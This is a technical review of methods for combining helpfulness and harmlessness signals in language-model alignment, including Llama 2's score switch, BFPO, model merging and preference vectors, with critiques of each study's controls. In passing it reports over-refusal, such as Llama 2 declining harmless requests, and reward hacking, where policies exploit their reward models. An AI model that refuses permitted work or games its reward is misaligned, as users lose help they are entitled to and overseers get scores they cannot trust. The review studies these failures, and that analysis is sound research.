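A developer who trains two reward models must also choose a rule for combining their scores into one reward. Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier, which beat seven fixed weights, is one such rule. Several other studies keep the scores separate and vary only the rule. They show how much a rule can improve results by itself, but not whether two reward models beat one, because none of them trained a pooled model. In the studies that tested a plain weighted sum at a range of weights, the new rules beat it only under certain conditions, such as when the measure of success was close to the rule's own objective.

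### Llama 2's switch between scores

For Llama 2, Meta's reward switched from one score to the other. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safe}} < 0.15,\\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tags marked prompts that might draw an unsafe response. Meta then converted the chosen score from a probability to an unbounded number and rescaled it to suit the KL penalty.

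On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all the unsafe responses. If the threshold catches a similar share on untagged prompts, the policy was rewarded for helpfulness alone on nearly half of its unsafe responses to those prompts.

The rule also has odd effects near the threshold. A response to an untagged prompt with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, however helpful it is. A response with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 0.9, so a difference of 0.02 in safety can change the reward by about four points on the unbounded scale. A safer response can even get a lower reward than the one that scored 0.14 for safety, since a safety score of 0.2 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 give a reward of 0.05. On tagged prompts helpfulness doesn't count, so a refusal with useful advice gets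 a higher reward than a curt one only if the safety model scores it higher.

Soon after the release, Lambert criticised the rule in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He thought it needed work for cases where the two scores strongly disagree, such as a response that is very helpful but unsafe, or the reverse. He also noted that the chat model refused up to 27% of borderline requests, and users complained that it wouldn't explain how to make spicy mayonnaise.

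The switch may not be the main cause of those refusals. Interconnects mentions a popular theory that Meta trained too long against reward models that are right only 65–75% of the time, and also suggests that the system prompt may have caused them. The XSTest results support the system prompt explanation, since Llama 2 refused far fewer safe prompts without its original system prompt. Meta didn't report comparing the switch with a weighted sum, so how much the switch itself contributed is unknown.

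### Rewarding responses that are good on both criteria

In a weighted sum, a very high score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on the other. Wang and colleagues designed a rule to prevent this. They call a response good on a criterion if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, which under the Bradley–Terry model has probability $\sigma(R - R^{\text{ref}})$. If people's judgements of a given response on the two criteria are independent, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The combined reward is the logarithm of that product:

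$$R_{\text{both}} = \log\sigma\big(R_{\text{help}} - R_{\text{help}}^{\text{ref}}\big) + \log\sigma\big(R_{\text{harmless}} - R_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

At a KL penalty strength of 1, the best policy for this reward is the starting policy with each response weighted by its chance of being good on both criteria.

When a score is well below the reference, its term rises almost point for point with the score. Above the reference, the term flattens towards zero. For example, if two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, a person would barely notice the difference between them, but training on the raw score makes the second about 10 times as likely relative to the first, compared with 1.01 times under the log-sigmoid rule.

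The first two responses in the following table come from an example by Wang and colleagues. The third swaps the second one's probabilities.

| Response | Beats reference on helpfulness | Beats reference on harmlessness | Sum of raw score leads | Good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Mostly harmless | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |
| Mostly helpful | 99% | 45% | 4.39 | 45% |

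All three responses have the same raw sum. Compared with the starting model, the log-sigmoid rule raises the probability of the balanced response relative to either of the others by a factor of 1.8 at a penalty strength of 1, and by a factor of about 400 at a strength of 0.1.

No fixed weight can rank the balanced response above both of the others, because extra weight on helpfulness favours the mostly helpful response and extra weight on harmlessness favours the mostly harmless one. Fixed weights can still reach the whole frontier because it is measured in average scores. A policy that gives each of the two lopsided responses half the time has the same average scores as one that always gives the balanced response, but its responses are good on both criteria only 45% of the time.

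To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a very small PaLM 2 model on HH-RLHF data. They scored its responses with larger evaluator reward models and counted how often a response beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The baseline was a plain weighted sum. They tried nine weights on helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best, 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

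For the reinforcement-learning runs, the appendix lists KL sweeps at only three of these weights (0.5, 0.6 and 0.7), with nine penalty strengths each. The plain sum therefore had at least 27 runs and the log-sigmoid rule had 14, one per penalty strength, so extra tuning is unlikely to explain the log-sigmoid rule's gain. Wang and colleagues chose the reference scores roughly, by analogy with the best weights, and thought better ones might exist.

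The KL sweep matters because the log-sigmoid rule gives a policy little extra reward for improving responses that are already good enough, so the policy needs a weaker KL penalty to reach the same KL divergence.

At every KL divergence Wang and colleagues plotted, the log-sigmoid policies had more responses that beat both medians than the plain-sum policies did. The gap widened at higher KL divergences, where the plain-sum policies exploited the reward models and their results got worse. The researchers also tested the log-sigmoid rule without any training, by drawing up to 191 responses from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The rule again beat a plain sum at its best weight of 0.5. Responses chosen this way stay fairly close to the starting model, where reward hacking is rare, so the researchers credit this gain to the rule's preference for balanced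 responses.

The success measure closely matches what the rule is designed to achieve. It counts a response as a success only if it scores better than the median on both criteria, and in the sampling test the rule used those medians, as estimated for the training reward models, as its reference scores. A response that is much more helpful than the median but very slightly more harmful counts as a failure. If the results had been plotted as average helpfulness against average harmlessness, the plain sum might have done as well as the rule or better.

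The prompts may also have made the task easier. All the training prompts came from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, because Bai and colleagues had trouble with too many harmlessness prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about requests where a policy has to choose between helping and refusing.

Some of the gain doesn't depend on having separate scores. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone, the log-sigmoid version beat the raw score, as judged by both the larger reward models and PaLM 2. It also produced fewer needless lists and less advice to see a professional. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero did worse than the raw score.

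A developer could also apply the log-sigmoid transformation to a pooled score, using the pooled score of a good response as the reference. Only the preference for balance between helpfulness and harmlessness requires two scores. A study that compared a log-sigmoid pair with an untransformed pooled model would therefore test the effects of separating the scores and transforming them at the same time.

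### A similar curve and an accidental control

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take a similar curve from economics, where another loaf of bread matters less to someone who already has plenty. Their function has a threshold $\tau$, a slope $\beta$ below it, and a curve above it:

$$f(R) = \begin{cases} \beta\,(R-\tau) & \text{if } R \le \tau,\\ \log(R-\tau+1) & \text{if } R > \tau.\end{cases}$$

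With the curvature switched off, the upper part is the straight line $R-\tau$.

They trained Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and applied this function only to the harmlessness score. A grid search on validation data selected a slope of 2 and a threshold of 0. The baseline summed the two scores with equal weights, and both designs used a KL penalty of 0.2. The baseline was not tested with other weights or KL penalties. Doubling the slope for low harmlessness scores resembles giving harmlessness more weight, which a plain sum could also have done.

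Excluding ties, a prompted model judge preferred the new policy in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the new policy won 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%. The judge's harmlessness instructions, as printed, end with a sample verdict of a tie, which may have encouraged ties.

The appendix to Maura-Rivero and colleagues' paper includes a variant that amounts to a control run. They applied the function to helpfulness instead, with a slope of 1, no curvature and a threshold of −3, which just adds three points to every helpfulness score. Adding a constant doesn't change the best policy, so this run had effectively the same reward as the baseline. On the test set, it won 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, the same as the headline result. A run that added five points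 won 47% and 57%, respectively.

Chance differences between runs, or the way training reacts to an offset in the rewards, can therefore produce a gain as large as the one reported. Another result also suggests this. With a slope of 1 and the curve switched on, the function only reduces the reward for harmlessness above the threshold, which should favour helpfulness, but the policy became very evasive and won just 7% of helpfulness comparisons. The experiment is weak evidence for this function, and it shows why studies of combining rules need several seeds.

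### Balancing the updates

Other methods leave the scores unchanged but adjust how much each one affects the training updates. Each score has a gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises that score fastest. An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), updates the network along the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Small steps in that direction raise both scores by about the same amount, unless no direction improves both. But the shorter gradient dominates the average, so a score that has almost stopped improving can slow the other's improvement.

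Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, address this by dividing each gradient by its length before taking the shortest weighted average. A second version divides by the square of the length. With only two criteria, the first version always gives the rescaled gradients equal weight, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is halfway between them. It therefore amounts to a weighted sum in which each score's weight is inversely proportional to the current length of its gradient.

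The experiments used Mistral-7B, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with the 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table shows average scores on test prompts from the same dataset.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Responses scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.3 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 1.8 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 5.9 | 80% |
| New method, divided by length | 7.5 | 7.9 | 84% |
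| New method, divided by length squared | 7.7 | 6.8 | 82% |

Compared with MGDA, dividing by length gained 2 points of harmlessness and very little helpfulness. The reward models used in training also produced these scores, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare the policies with the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 attacks. It rated the policy trained by dividing by length above Safe RLHF. It also rated that policy well above the one trained by dividing by length squared, although the reward models had given the two fairly similar scores.

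Safe RLHF's poor result is probably due to its cost limit. Harmlessness here is the cost with its sign reversed, so the starting model's average cost was already −1.8. If the limit was zero, the starting model already met it, and training would have raised the multiplier little, if at all. Li and colleagues suspect this too. A stricter limit, such as Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, would have required more harmlessness.

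The table does not include a fixed weighted sum. Li and colleagues tested one separately against a version of their method that accepts chosen weights, using helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their method did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the fixed sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. This test is fairer than the table, although it covers only four weights, and it shows a much less general advantage for their method.

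Another result raises doubts about the tuning. On HH-RLHF prompts, a policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.4 on helpfulness, while the new method scored 12.6. Training on helpfulness alone should raise that score at least as much as training on both scores, so the helpfulness-only policy was probably over-optimised or generalised badly to the new prompts.

### When one score falls as the total rises

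A combined reward can rise while one of its parts falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain this with a formula that follows from the tilted policy. Suppose a small step of size $\eta$ multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the combined reward, and then makes the probabilities add up to one again. The average score on criterion $m$ changes by approximately

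$$\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}(R_m, R),$$

where the covariance is over the policy's current responses to a prompt, averaged across prompts. A criterion improves only if responses with a high combined reward also tend to score well on it.

This limits which weights can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, helpfulness rises under a weighted sum only when $w + (1-w)\rho$ is positive, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.65 on HH-RLHF. With that value, both scores rise if $w$ is between about 0.39 and 0.61. Below that range helpfulness falls from the first step, and above it harmlessness does. These limits are rough because the formula requires the Pearson correlation among responses to the same prompt, and they shift as the policy changes.

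Lu and Jiang tested nine combining rules, including the plain sum and MGDA, on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results come from mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They counted a run as having interference if one score fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another improved. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, including runs with their own new rule, and accuracy was always the score that fell.

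The best rule depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 42 points from its peak under MGDA and 14 points under an equal-weight sum. On Qwen3-1.7B, MGDA improved all three scores, while accuracy fell 20 points under the equal-weight sum, the only rule that showed interference. Each figure comes from a single run, but the reversal is a good reason to be wary of results on only one model, such as those from Li and colleagues on Mistral-7B.

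Unstable training alone doesn't explain the falls. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, it finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when they trained it on all three scores with equal weights.

Their rule, COVER, increases a score's weight whenever its covariance is below a target. At the highest target they tried, final accuracy averaged 43.5% over three seeds, versus 35.8% for equal weights, while the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The covariance never reached this target, so the rule raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. A fixed accuracy weight of around 74% might give much the same result, so it would be the obvious control. Lu and Jiang did try unequal fixed weights on an instruction-following test, where COVER ended within 0.03 of the equal-weight sum on every score.

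They also ran experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, but their main analysis covers mathematics, instructions, code and summaries. A policy can in principle be accurate, brief and clear at once when it solves a mathematics problem, but it is harder to be both helpful and harmless when answering a dangerous request. A rule that prevents interference on mathematics problems might therefore do less for harmlessness.

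### Methods that aim for a whole frontier

Some methods, such as HaM from Mukherjee and colleagues, aim for many trade-offs in one training run. HaM gives one network five output heads, each acting as a separate policy, and trains them together to maximise hypervolume, the area their results dominate. For one policy, this area is the product of its two results, so a lopsided policy scores poorly, much as it does under the log-sigmoid rule. With several policies, HaM counts overlapping areas only once, which favours heads whose results are spread out.

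HaM raises the probability of existing responses in the dataset, giving more weight to those with high reward scores, rather than maximising the scores of newly written responses. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with two baselines on OPT models (an open family from Meta) with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. One baseline is given target scores in its prompt. The other uses a weighted sum of the scores and is trained in the same way as HaM, but only at a limited number of weights. They left out weighted-sum reinforcement learning because earlier work had found that the prompt-based baseline performed better.

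They report a better frontier for HaM across their datasets. That result doesn't show whether HaM would beat a well-swept reinforcement-learning baseline, and their plots have the weaknesses described earlier.

MI-EPO, from Xie and colleagues, trains one policy that takes the desired weights in its prompt. The policy generates two responses, each reward model picks the better one, and the policy learns from those choices, weighted as the prompt specifies. Xie and colleagues noticed that policies trained with an existing method of this kind, MO-ODPO, gave similar responses whatever the weights, so they added a loss term that makes a response less likely under weights other than the ones that produced it.

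With that term switched off, MI-EPO is the same as MO-ODPO, so comparing the two isolates the term's effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, adding the term raised the hypervolume from 1.54 to 2.70, or 75%. (The paper's text gives 68.8%, which doesn't match its table.) On HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B, the hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98, or 18%. The scores came from public reward models, apparently the same ones used to pick the better responses during training.

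Both methods combine the criteria with the same weights, so the gain must come from how well the policy follows its instructions. Consistent with this, the spread of scores under any given set of weights fell by about half on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gain was large, and by only 9% on HH-RLHF. Xie and colleagues didn't include a sweep of separate policies, each trained at one fixed weight. Each of those policies would have only one set of weights to follow, so the sweep might have matched MI-EPO, though it would have required much more training.

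Takakura and colleagues train a policy to do well when someone draws several responses and keeps the best one for whichever criterion matters at the time. They call this meta-alignment, and illustrate it with responses that are numbers $y$ between 0 and 1 and two conflicting rewards, $1-y^2$ and $1-(1-y)^2$. A policy trained on an equal-weight sum of the rewards always answers 0.5, so it scores 0.75 on both with or without selection. If someone will choose the better of two responses, the best policy spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. It averages 0.67 on each reward without selection, but 0.83 on whichever reward is used to choose.

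The experiments on HH-RLHF showed the same pattern. Takakura and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and scored it with their larger evaluator reward models. They varied the weights for both meta-alignment and the plain sum, and adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold every policy near the same KL divergence. Without selection, meta-alignment didn't beat the plain sum. When they kept the best of four responses, meta-alignment had the better frontier. They found the same with the best of eight, and with Mistral 7B. They reported the results only as plots, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

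This is one of the best-controlled comparisons of combining rules, with a range of weights, matched KL divergence and larger evaluators. The plain sum performed about as well as the other rules when each policy generated a single response, as theory predicts for average scores.

With selection, the helpfulness term in the training objective scores the response picked for helpfulness, and the harmlessness term scores the one picked for harmlessness. If the plotted frontier uses the same definition, each point combines scores from two different responses to the same prompt, but an assistant can send only one. Its developer would want to know how harmless the most helpful of the four responses is. On a dangerous request, that response could score much lower on harmlessness than the plotted value.

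## Training on pooled or separated preference data without a reward model

Every design discussed so far uses at least one reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without one and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It relies on the earlier result that a response's score equals $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores:

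$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

If people choose response A over response B 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 1 for A over B. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the policy's odds of writing A instead of B are then about 22,000 times the starting model's. Perfect reinforcement learning against a perfectly fitted reward model would give the same odds. If the labels mix helpfulness and harmlessness, and A wins a fraction $q$ of them, the loss is lowest when the expression equals $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is also the reward gap that a pooled reward model is trained toward.

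DPO removes one difficulty from the comparison, because there are no reward models whose sizes need to match. What remains is a question about data and labels. A developer can pool the comparisons, combine the two labels on each pair into one before training, or train a policy for each criterion and combine the policies afterwards. In the ideal case, the best policy for a weighted sum of scores is

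$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{help}}(y)^{w}\;\pi_{\text{harmless}}(y)^{1-w},$$

where $\pi_{\text{help}}$ and $\pi_{\text{harmless}}$ are the best policies for each criterion alone. Sampling whole responses from this formula is hard, so researchers usually average the two networks' parameters instead, which is only a rough substitute.

### One ranking from two labels

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine the labels before training. Their method, BFPO, needs to know which of two responses is more helpful and whether each is safe. It ranks helpful safe responses highest, then unhelpful safe ones, then unhelpful harmful ones, and puts helpful harmful ones last. With $s = 1$ for a safe response and $s = 0$ for an unsafe one, the target for the more helpful response's lead is

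$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}\,s_{\text{more helpful}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{less helpful}} - \alpha.$$

The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative target means training favours the less helpful response. The loss is the squared difference between the target, $g/\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the policy's actual lead, measured in log-probabilities relative to the starting model. The squared form comes from an earlier method, identity preference optimisation (IPO). When a pair always has the same winner, DPO's loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, so the policy can push the loser's probability towards zero. The squared loss penalises leads that overshoot its finite target.

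The targets imply a reward for each response. Let $p$ be the chance that a response beats a random alternative on helpfulness, and $E$ the share of responses that are safe. Averaging the targets over alternatives gives, up to a constant,

$$p\,(s + E - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}s.$$

If half the responses are safe, helpfulness raises the reward of a safe response by at most half a point and lowers that of an unsafe one by at most half a point. A weighted sum can't do this, because it rewards helpfulness equally in safe and unsafe responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of this kind. The proof and the calculation above both assume that a response's safety is unrelated to whether it loses on helpfulness. On dangerous requests, refusals tend to be both safer and less helpful, so the equivalence is only approximate where helpfulness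 and safety conflict.

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of instruction-following comparisons, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the naive mixtures, the preferred response was the more helpful one in UltraFeedback pairs and the safer one in PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They tested helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares a policy's answers with a reference model's. To test safety, they used a classifier from the HarmBench project to label responses to four sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful text.

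| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety pairs only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, naive mixture | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, naive mixture | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| Weighted-sum reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 64.9% |
| BFPO | 13.3% | 95.2% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy trained with DPO on the mixture learned mainly from the helpfulness data. That can't fully explain the result, because this policy was less safe than the one trained on helpfulness data alone. Training on the same mixture with IPO instead produced a policy that was 50 points safer, so the choice of loss mattered far more than the pooling.

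BFPO's lead over IPO is much smaller, and its source is unclear. BFPO also draws equal numbers of pairs from each dataset at every update. Without this balancing, and with $\alpha$ set to zero, its policy gave harmless responses 88.8% of the time and won 15.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The combined labels alone therefore made the policy somewhat more helpful than IPO's, but no safer. Restoring the balanced batches raised the harmless rate to 92.9%, and restoring $\alpha$ raised it to 95.2%. Because the two datasets were the same size, random batches would already have been roughly balanced, so the four-point gain from exact balance may partly be chance variation between runs.

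Zhang and colleagues did little tuning of the baselines. They used a penalty strength of 0.01 for every method, taken from an existing training recipe, although the setting has a different effect in each loss. Raising it to 0.1 for BFPO lowered the harmless rate to 81.5% and the AlpacaEval win rate to 6.4%, so the baselines could also have been far from their best settings. They tried five values of $\alpha$ for BFPO. At 0.3, BFPO beat the IPO mixture on both measures, with a 14.1% win rate and a 91.7% harmless rate, but this compares five BFPO settings with IPO at a single mixing ratio. When they trained small add-on weights instead of selected layers of the network, BFPO's safety lead over IPO shrank to 0.8 points.

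The poor result for weighted-sum reinforcement learning is weak evidence against separate reward models, because a single public reward model supplied both scores. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that this model barely distinguished the policy's good responses from its bad ones.

The BFPO paper's main claim is that BFPO matches the safety of other methods with under 10% of their computation, human prompting and annotation. The supporting comparison lists data and training rounds instead of measured compute: 30,000 examples and one round for BFPO, 300,000 examples and three rounds for a Safe RLHF model, and a million examples and six rounds for Llama 2. BFPO also relied on PKU-SafeRLHF labels that other people had already paid for. The training itself certainly took little compute, at about 24 A100-hours after a similar amount of initial fine-tuning.

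The classifier's test supports the safety half of the claim, with the Safe RLHF model giving harmless responses 91.2% of the time and Llama 2 96.2%. BFPO also has the highest overall safety score, but only because that score includes questions testing whether a model recognises bias, toxicity and unethical conduct. The Mistral policy trained on helpfulness pairs alone did as well as BFPO on those questions, so BFPO's advantage in the overall score probably comes from the base model.

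In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues improved an existing chat model using 1,500 prompts to which it had responded harmfully. Training took about ten minutes and raised the harmless rate from 62.9% to 88.8%, compared with 74.4% for DPO. The HarmBench classifier labelled both the training and test responses, so some of the gain may reflect the classifier's quirks. Neither experiment tested for over-refusal.

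### Changing the mixture

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, keep the data pooled but adjust the mixture during training. They first train a specialist policy on each dataset with DPO and record its loss on every pair. A single generalist policy then trains on its excess loss,

$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{generalist}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{specialist}},\; 0\big),$$

which reaches zero once the generalist fits a pair as well as the specialist does. One version of the method gives more weight to whichever dataset has the largest excess loss, and the other draws more pairs from it.

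The experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness used UltraFeedback and the harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. IFEval measures how often responses follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Toxigen measures how often the policy avoids toxic text.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Toxigen, non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.3% | 8.6% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness specialist | 42.5% | 17.6% | 36.1% |
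| Harmlessness specialist | 29.0% | 6.7% | 100.0% |
| Pooled in proportion to dataset size | 41.2% | 6.9% | 100.0% |
| Pooled in equal shares | 44.2% | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| Parameters averaged, half from each specialist | 39.4% | 12.2% | 100.0% |
| Parameters averaged, three-quarters from the helpfulness specialist | 44.0% | 15.7% | 78.2% |
| Adaptive sampling | 44.6% | 16.9% | 100.0% |

Whether separate training looks better than pooling depends on the proportions of the pooled data. The even average of the specialists scores higher on AlpacaEval than the policy trained on the pool in its natural proportions (12.2% against 6.9%). However, the policy trained on a pool with equal shares beats the even average on both helpfulness tests, with almost the same Toxigen score. It also roughly matches the helpfulness of the average that leans towards the helpfulness specialist, and its Toxigen score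 is 22 points higher.

This result fits the theory that, when criteria have different prompts, a large enough network needn't lose anything from pooling. The equal-share policy scored close to the better specialist on every test and beat it on IFEval. Adaptive sampling raised the average of the three tests by only about 0.6 points and needed twice as many updates because it required training the specialists first.

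Equal shares sometimes hurt performance, however. When Corrado and colleagues combined different helpfulness data with coding and harmlessness data, the equal-share policy scored 27.7% on one coding test, down from 49.9% for the starting model. It averaged 45.0% over five tests, while the two adaptive versions averaged 53.2% and 54.4%. Either part of the method alone produced most of that gain. Clipping the loss at zero with fixed equal weights gave averages of 52.1% and 52.6%, and using adaptive weights without clipping when the policy was updated gave 51.4% and 52.6%.

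Each figure comes from a single trained model, and the baselines used the same training settings as the new method. Toxigen was the only test of harm, and it can't distinguish the best methods because several scored almost 100%. Corrado and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, so the near-perfect scores could come from policies that are too cautious.

### Mixing data or merging policies

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, reach the opposite conclusion about merging. They trained chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. To merge models, they sorted the datasets into five groups by what the labels measured, trained a policy on each group and merged the five policies. They compared three ways of mixing the data with 13 merging methods, 12 existing and one of their own.

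Their own method, RESM, works on the differences between each layer of each policy and the same layer of the starting model. It breaks these differences into directions, keeps the most important ones, reduces the overlap between policies and gives more weight to policies with unusually large parameter changes.

The table shows their main results. The helpfulness column averages scores on eight tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A safety classifier judged responses to harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, and GPT-4o checked whether the policy answered the harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

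| Starting model | Policy | Helpfulness | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before training | 58.8 | 91.2% | 27.0% |
| | Best data mixture | 60.4 | 92.1% | 50.1% |
| | Plain average of five policies | 59.6 | 91.7% | 41.5% |
| | RESM | 59.6 | 89.9% | 69.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Before training | 41.7 | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| | Best data mixture | 42.5 | 81.9% | 75.3% |
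| | Plain average of five policies | 42.4 | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| | RESM | 43.2 | 84.3% | 80.3% |

Yang and colleagues average the last two columns into one harmlessness score, which obscures the Llama 3 results. The RESM policy answered far more harmless prompts than the best mixture, but it was less safe on harmful prompts and less helpful on ordinary tasks. This looks more like a move along the frontier than an outward shift of it. RESM leads the best mixture by 4.8 points in the paper's summary measure, which also includes honesty, but the lead would be about 0.4 points without the OR-Bench results.

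The Mistral results support merging more strongly, because RESM leads on all three columns and is only slightly behind the best mixture on honesty. But plain averaging did worse than the best mixture on all three columns for both models. The gain on Mistral therefore comes from RESM's extra steps, not from separate training alone.

The tuning was uneven. Yang and colleagues tried eight combinations of penalty strength and learning rate for the individual policies and kept the best ones. For the simplest mixture, they tried only three ratios of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data: 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 20. None is close to the equal shares that worked well in Corrado and colleagues' two-dataset experiment. Picking the best of 13 merging methods but only three mixtures also gives merging more chances to look good.

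The choice of data could easily matter more than the choice between mixing and merging. The Llama 3 policy trained only on PKU-SafeRLHF and one other dataset labelled for both criteria answered 58.9% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, more than policies trained on any of the three mixtures of all ten datasets.

### Adding the difference between opposite policies

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two policies for each criterion. One learns from the original labels and the other from the same labels reversed, which teaches it to be unhelpful or harmful. Subtracting the second network's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector. The final policy adds both vectors to the starting model:

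$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_{\text{help}}\,(\theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}) + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,(\theta_{\text{harmless}+} - \theta_{\text{harmless}-}).$$

A developer can adjust the trade-off in seconds by changing the two scaling factors, which Liang and colleagues set to 1 in their main tests.

All the policies were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. One baseline, a version of rewarded soups, averages two policies trained with PPO on separate reward models. The table gives GPT-4o's scores and refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B, along with win rates from human raters. In the human test, more than three people ranked the four methods' responses to each question. The questions came in ten sets, each with five on helpfulness and five on harmlessness.

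| Method | GPT-4o, helpful | GPT-4o, harmless | Benign questions refused | Human wins, helpful | Human wins, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| BFPO, rewritten | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 77.5% | 52.2% |

People found the preference-vector policy the most helpful, and on harmlessness it was close to the two methods that use reward models. With about 50 questions on each criterion, the small harmlessness gaps could be due to chance, but the helpfulness gap is too large to dismiss as chance. Training it took 4 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 19 for Safe RLHF and 31 for rewarded soups.

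BFPO scored poorly on harmlessness here, which conflicts with the 95% rate reported in its own paper. Liang and colleagues rewrote BFPO's squared loss in the form of DPO's loss, which removes the finite targets. This change could have a large effect, since DPO and IPO differed by 50 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Liang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that picks the more helpful response only when both are safe, and it scored 5.60 on helpfulness and 6.53 on harmlessness with GPT-4o.

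The preference-vector policy beats both of these single-policy designs on GPT-4o's two scores, but it moves further from the starting model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the parameter changes from the helpful and unhelpful policies have a cosine similarity of −0.71, where −1 means opposite directions. If the two changes are equally large, subtracting one from the other gives a vector about 1.85 times as long as the helpful change. The method then adds two such vectors.

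Liang and colleagues compared the full vectors with the helpful and harmless changes alone, and the full vectors did better on all three models. But they didn't scale the shorter vectors up to the same length, so a bigger step could explain part of the gain. A pooled policy could also take a bigger step. A researcher could train one policy on pooled labels and another on the same labels reversed, then add their difference to the starting model. This control would show whether separating the criteria helps or the benefit comes from the reversed labels.

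The over-refusal test used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that don't look dangerous. The preference-vector policy refused about half as many of these questions as the policies trained with reward models, but more than the BFPO policy did. TruthfulQA would detect a very cautious policy, but XSTest or OR-Bench would be harder tests.

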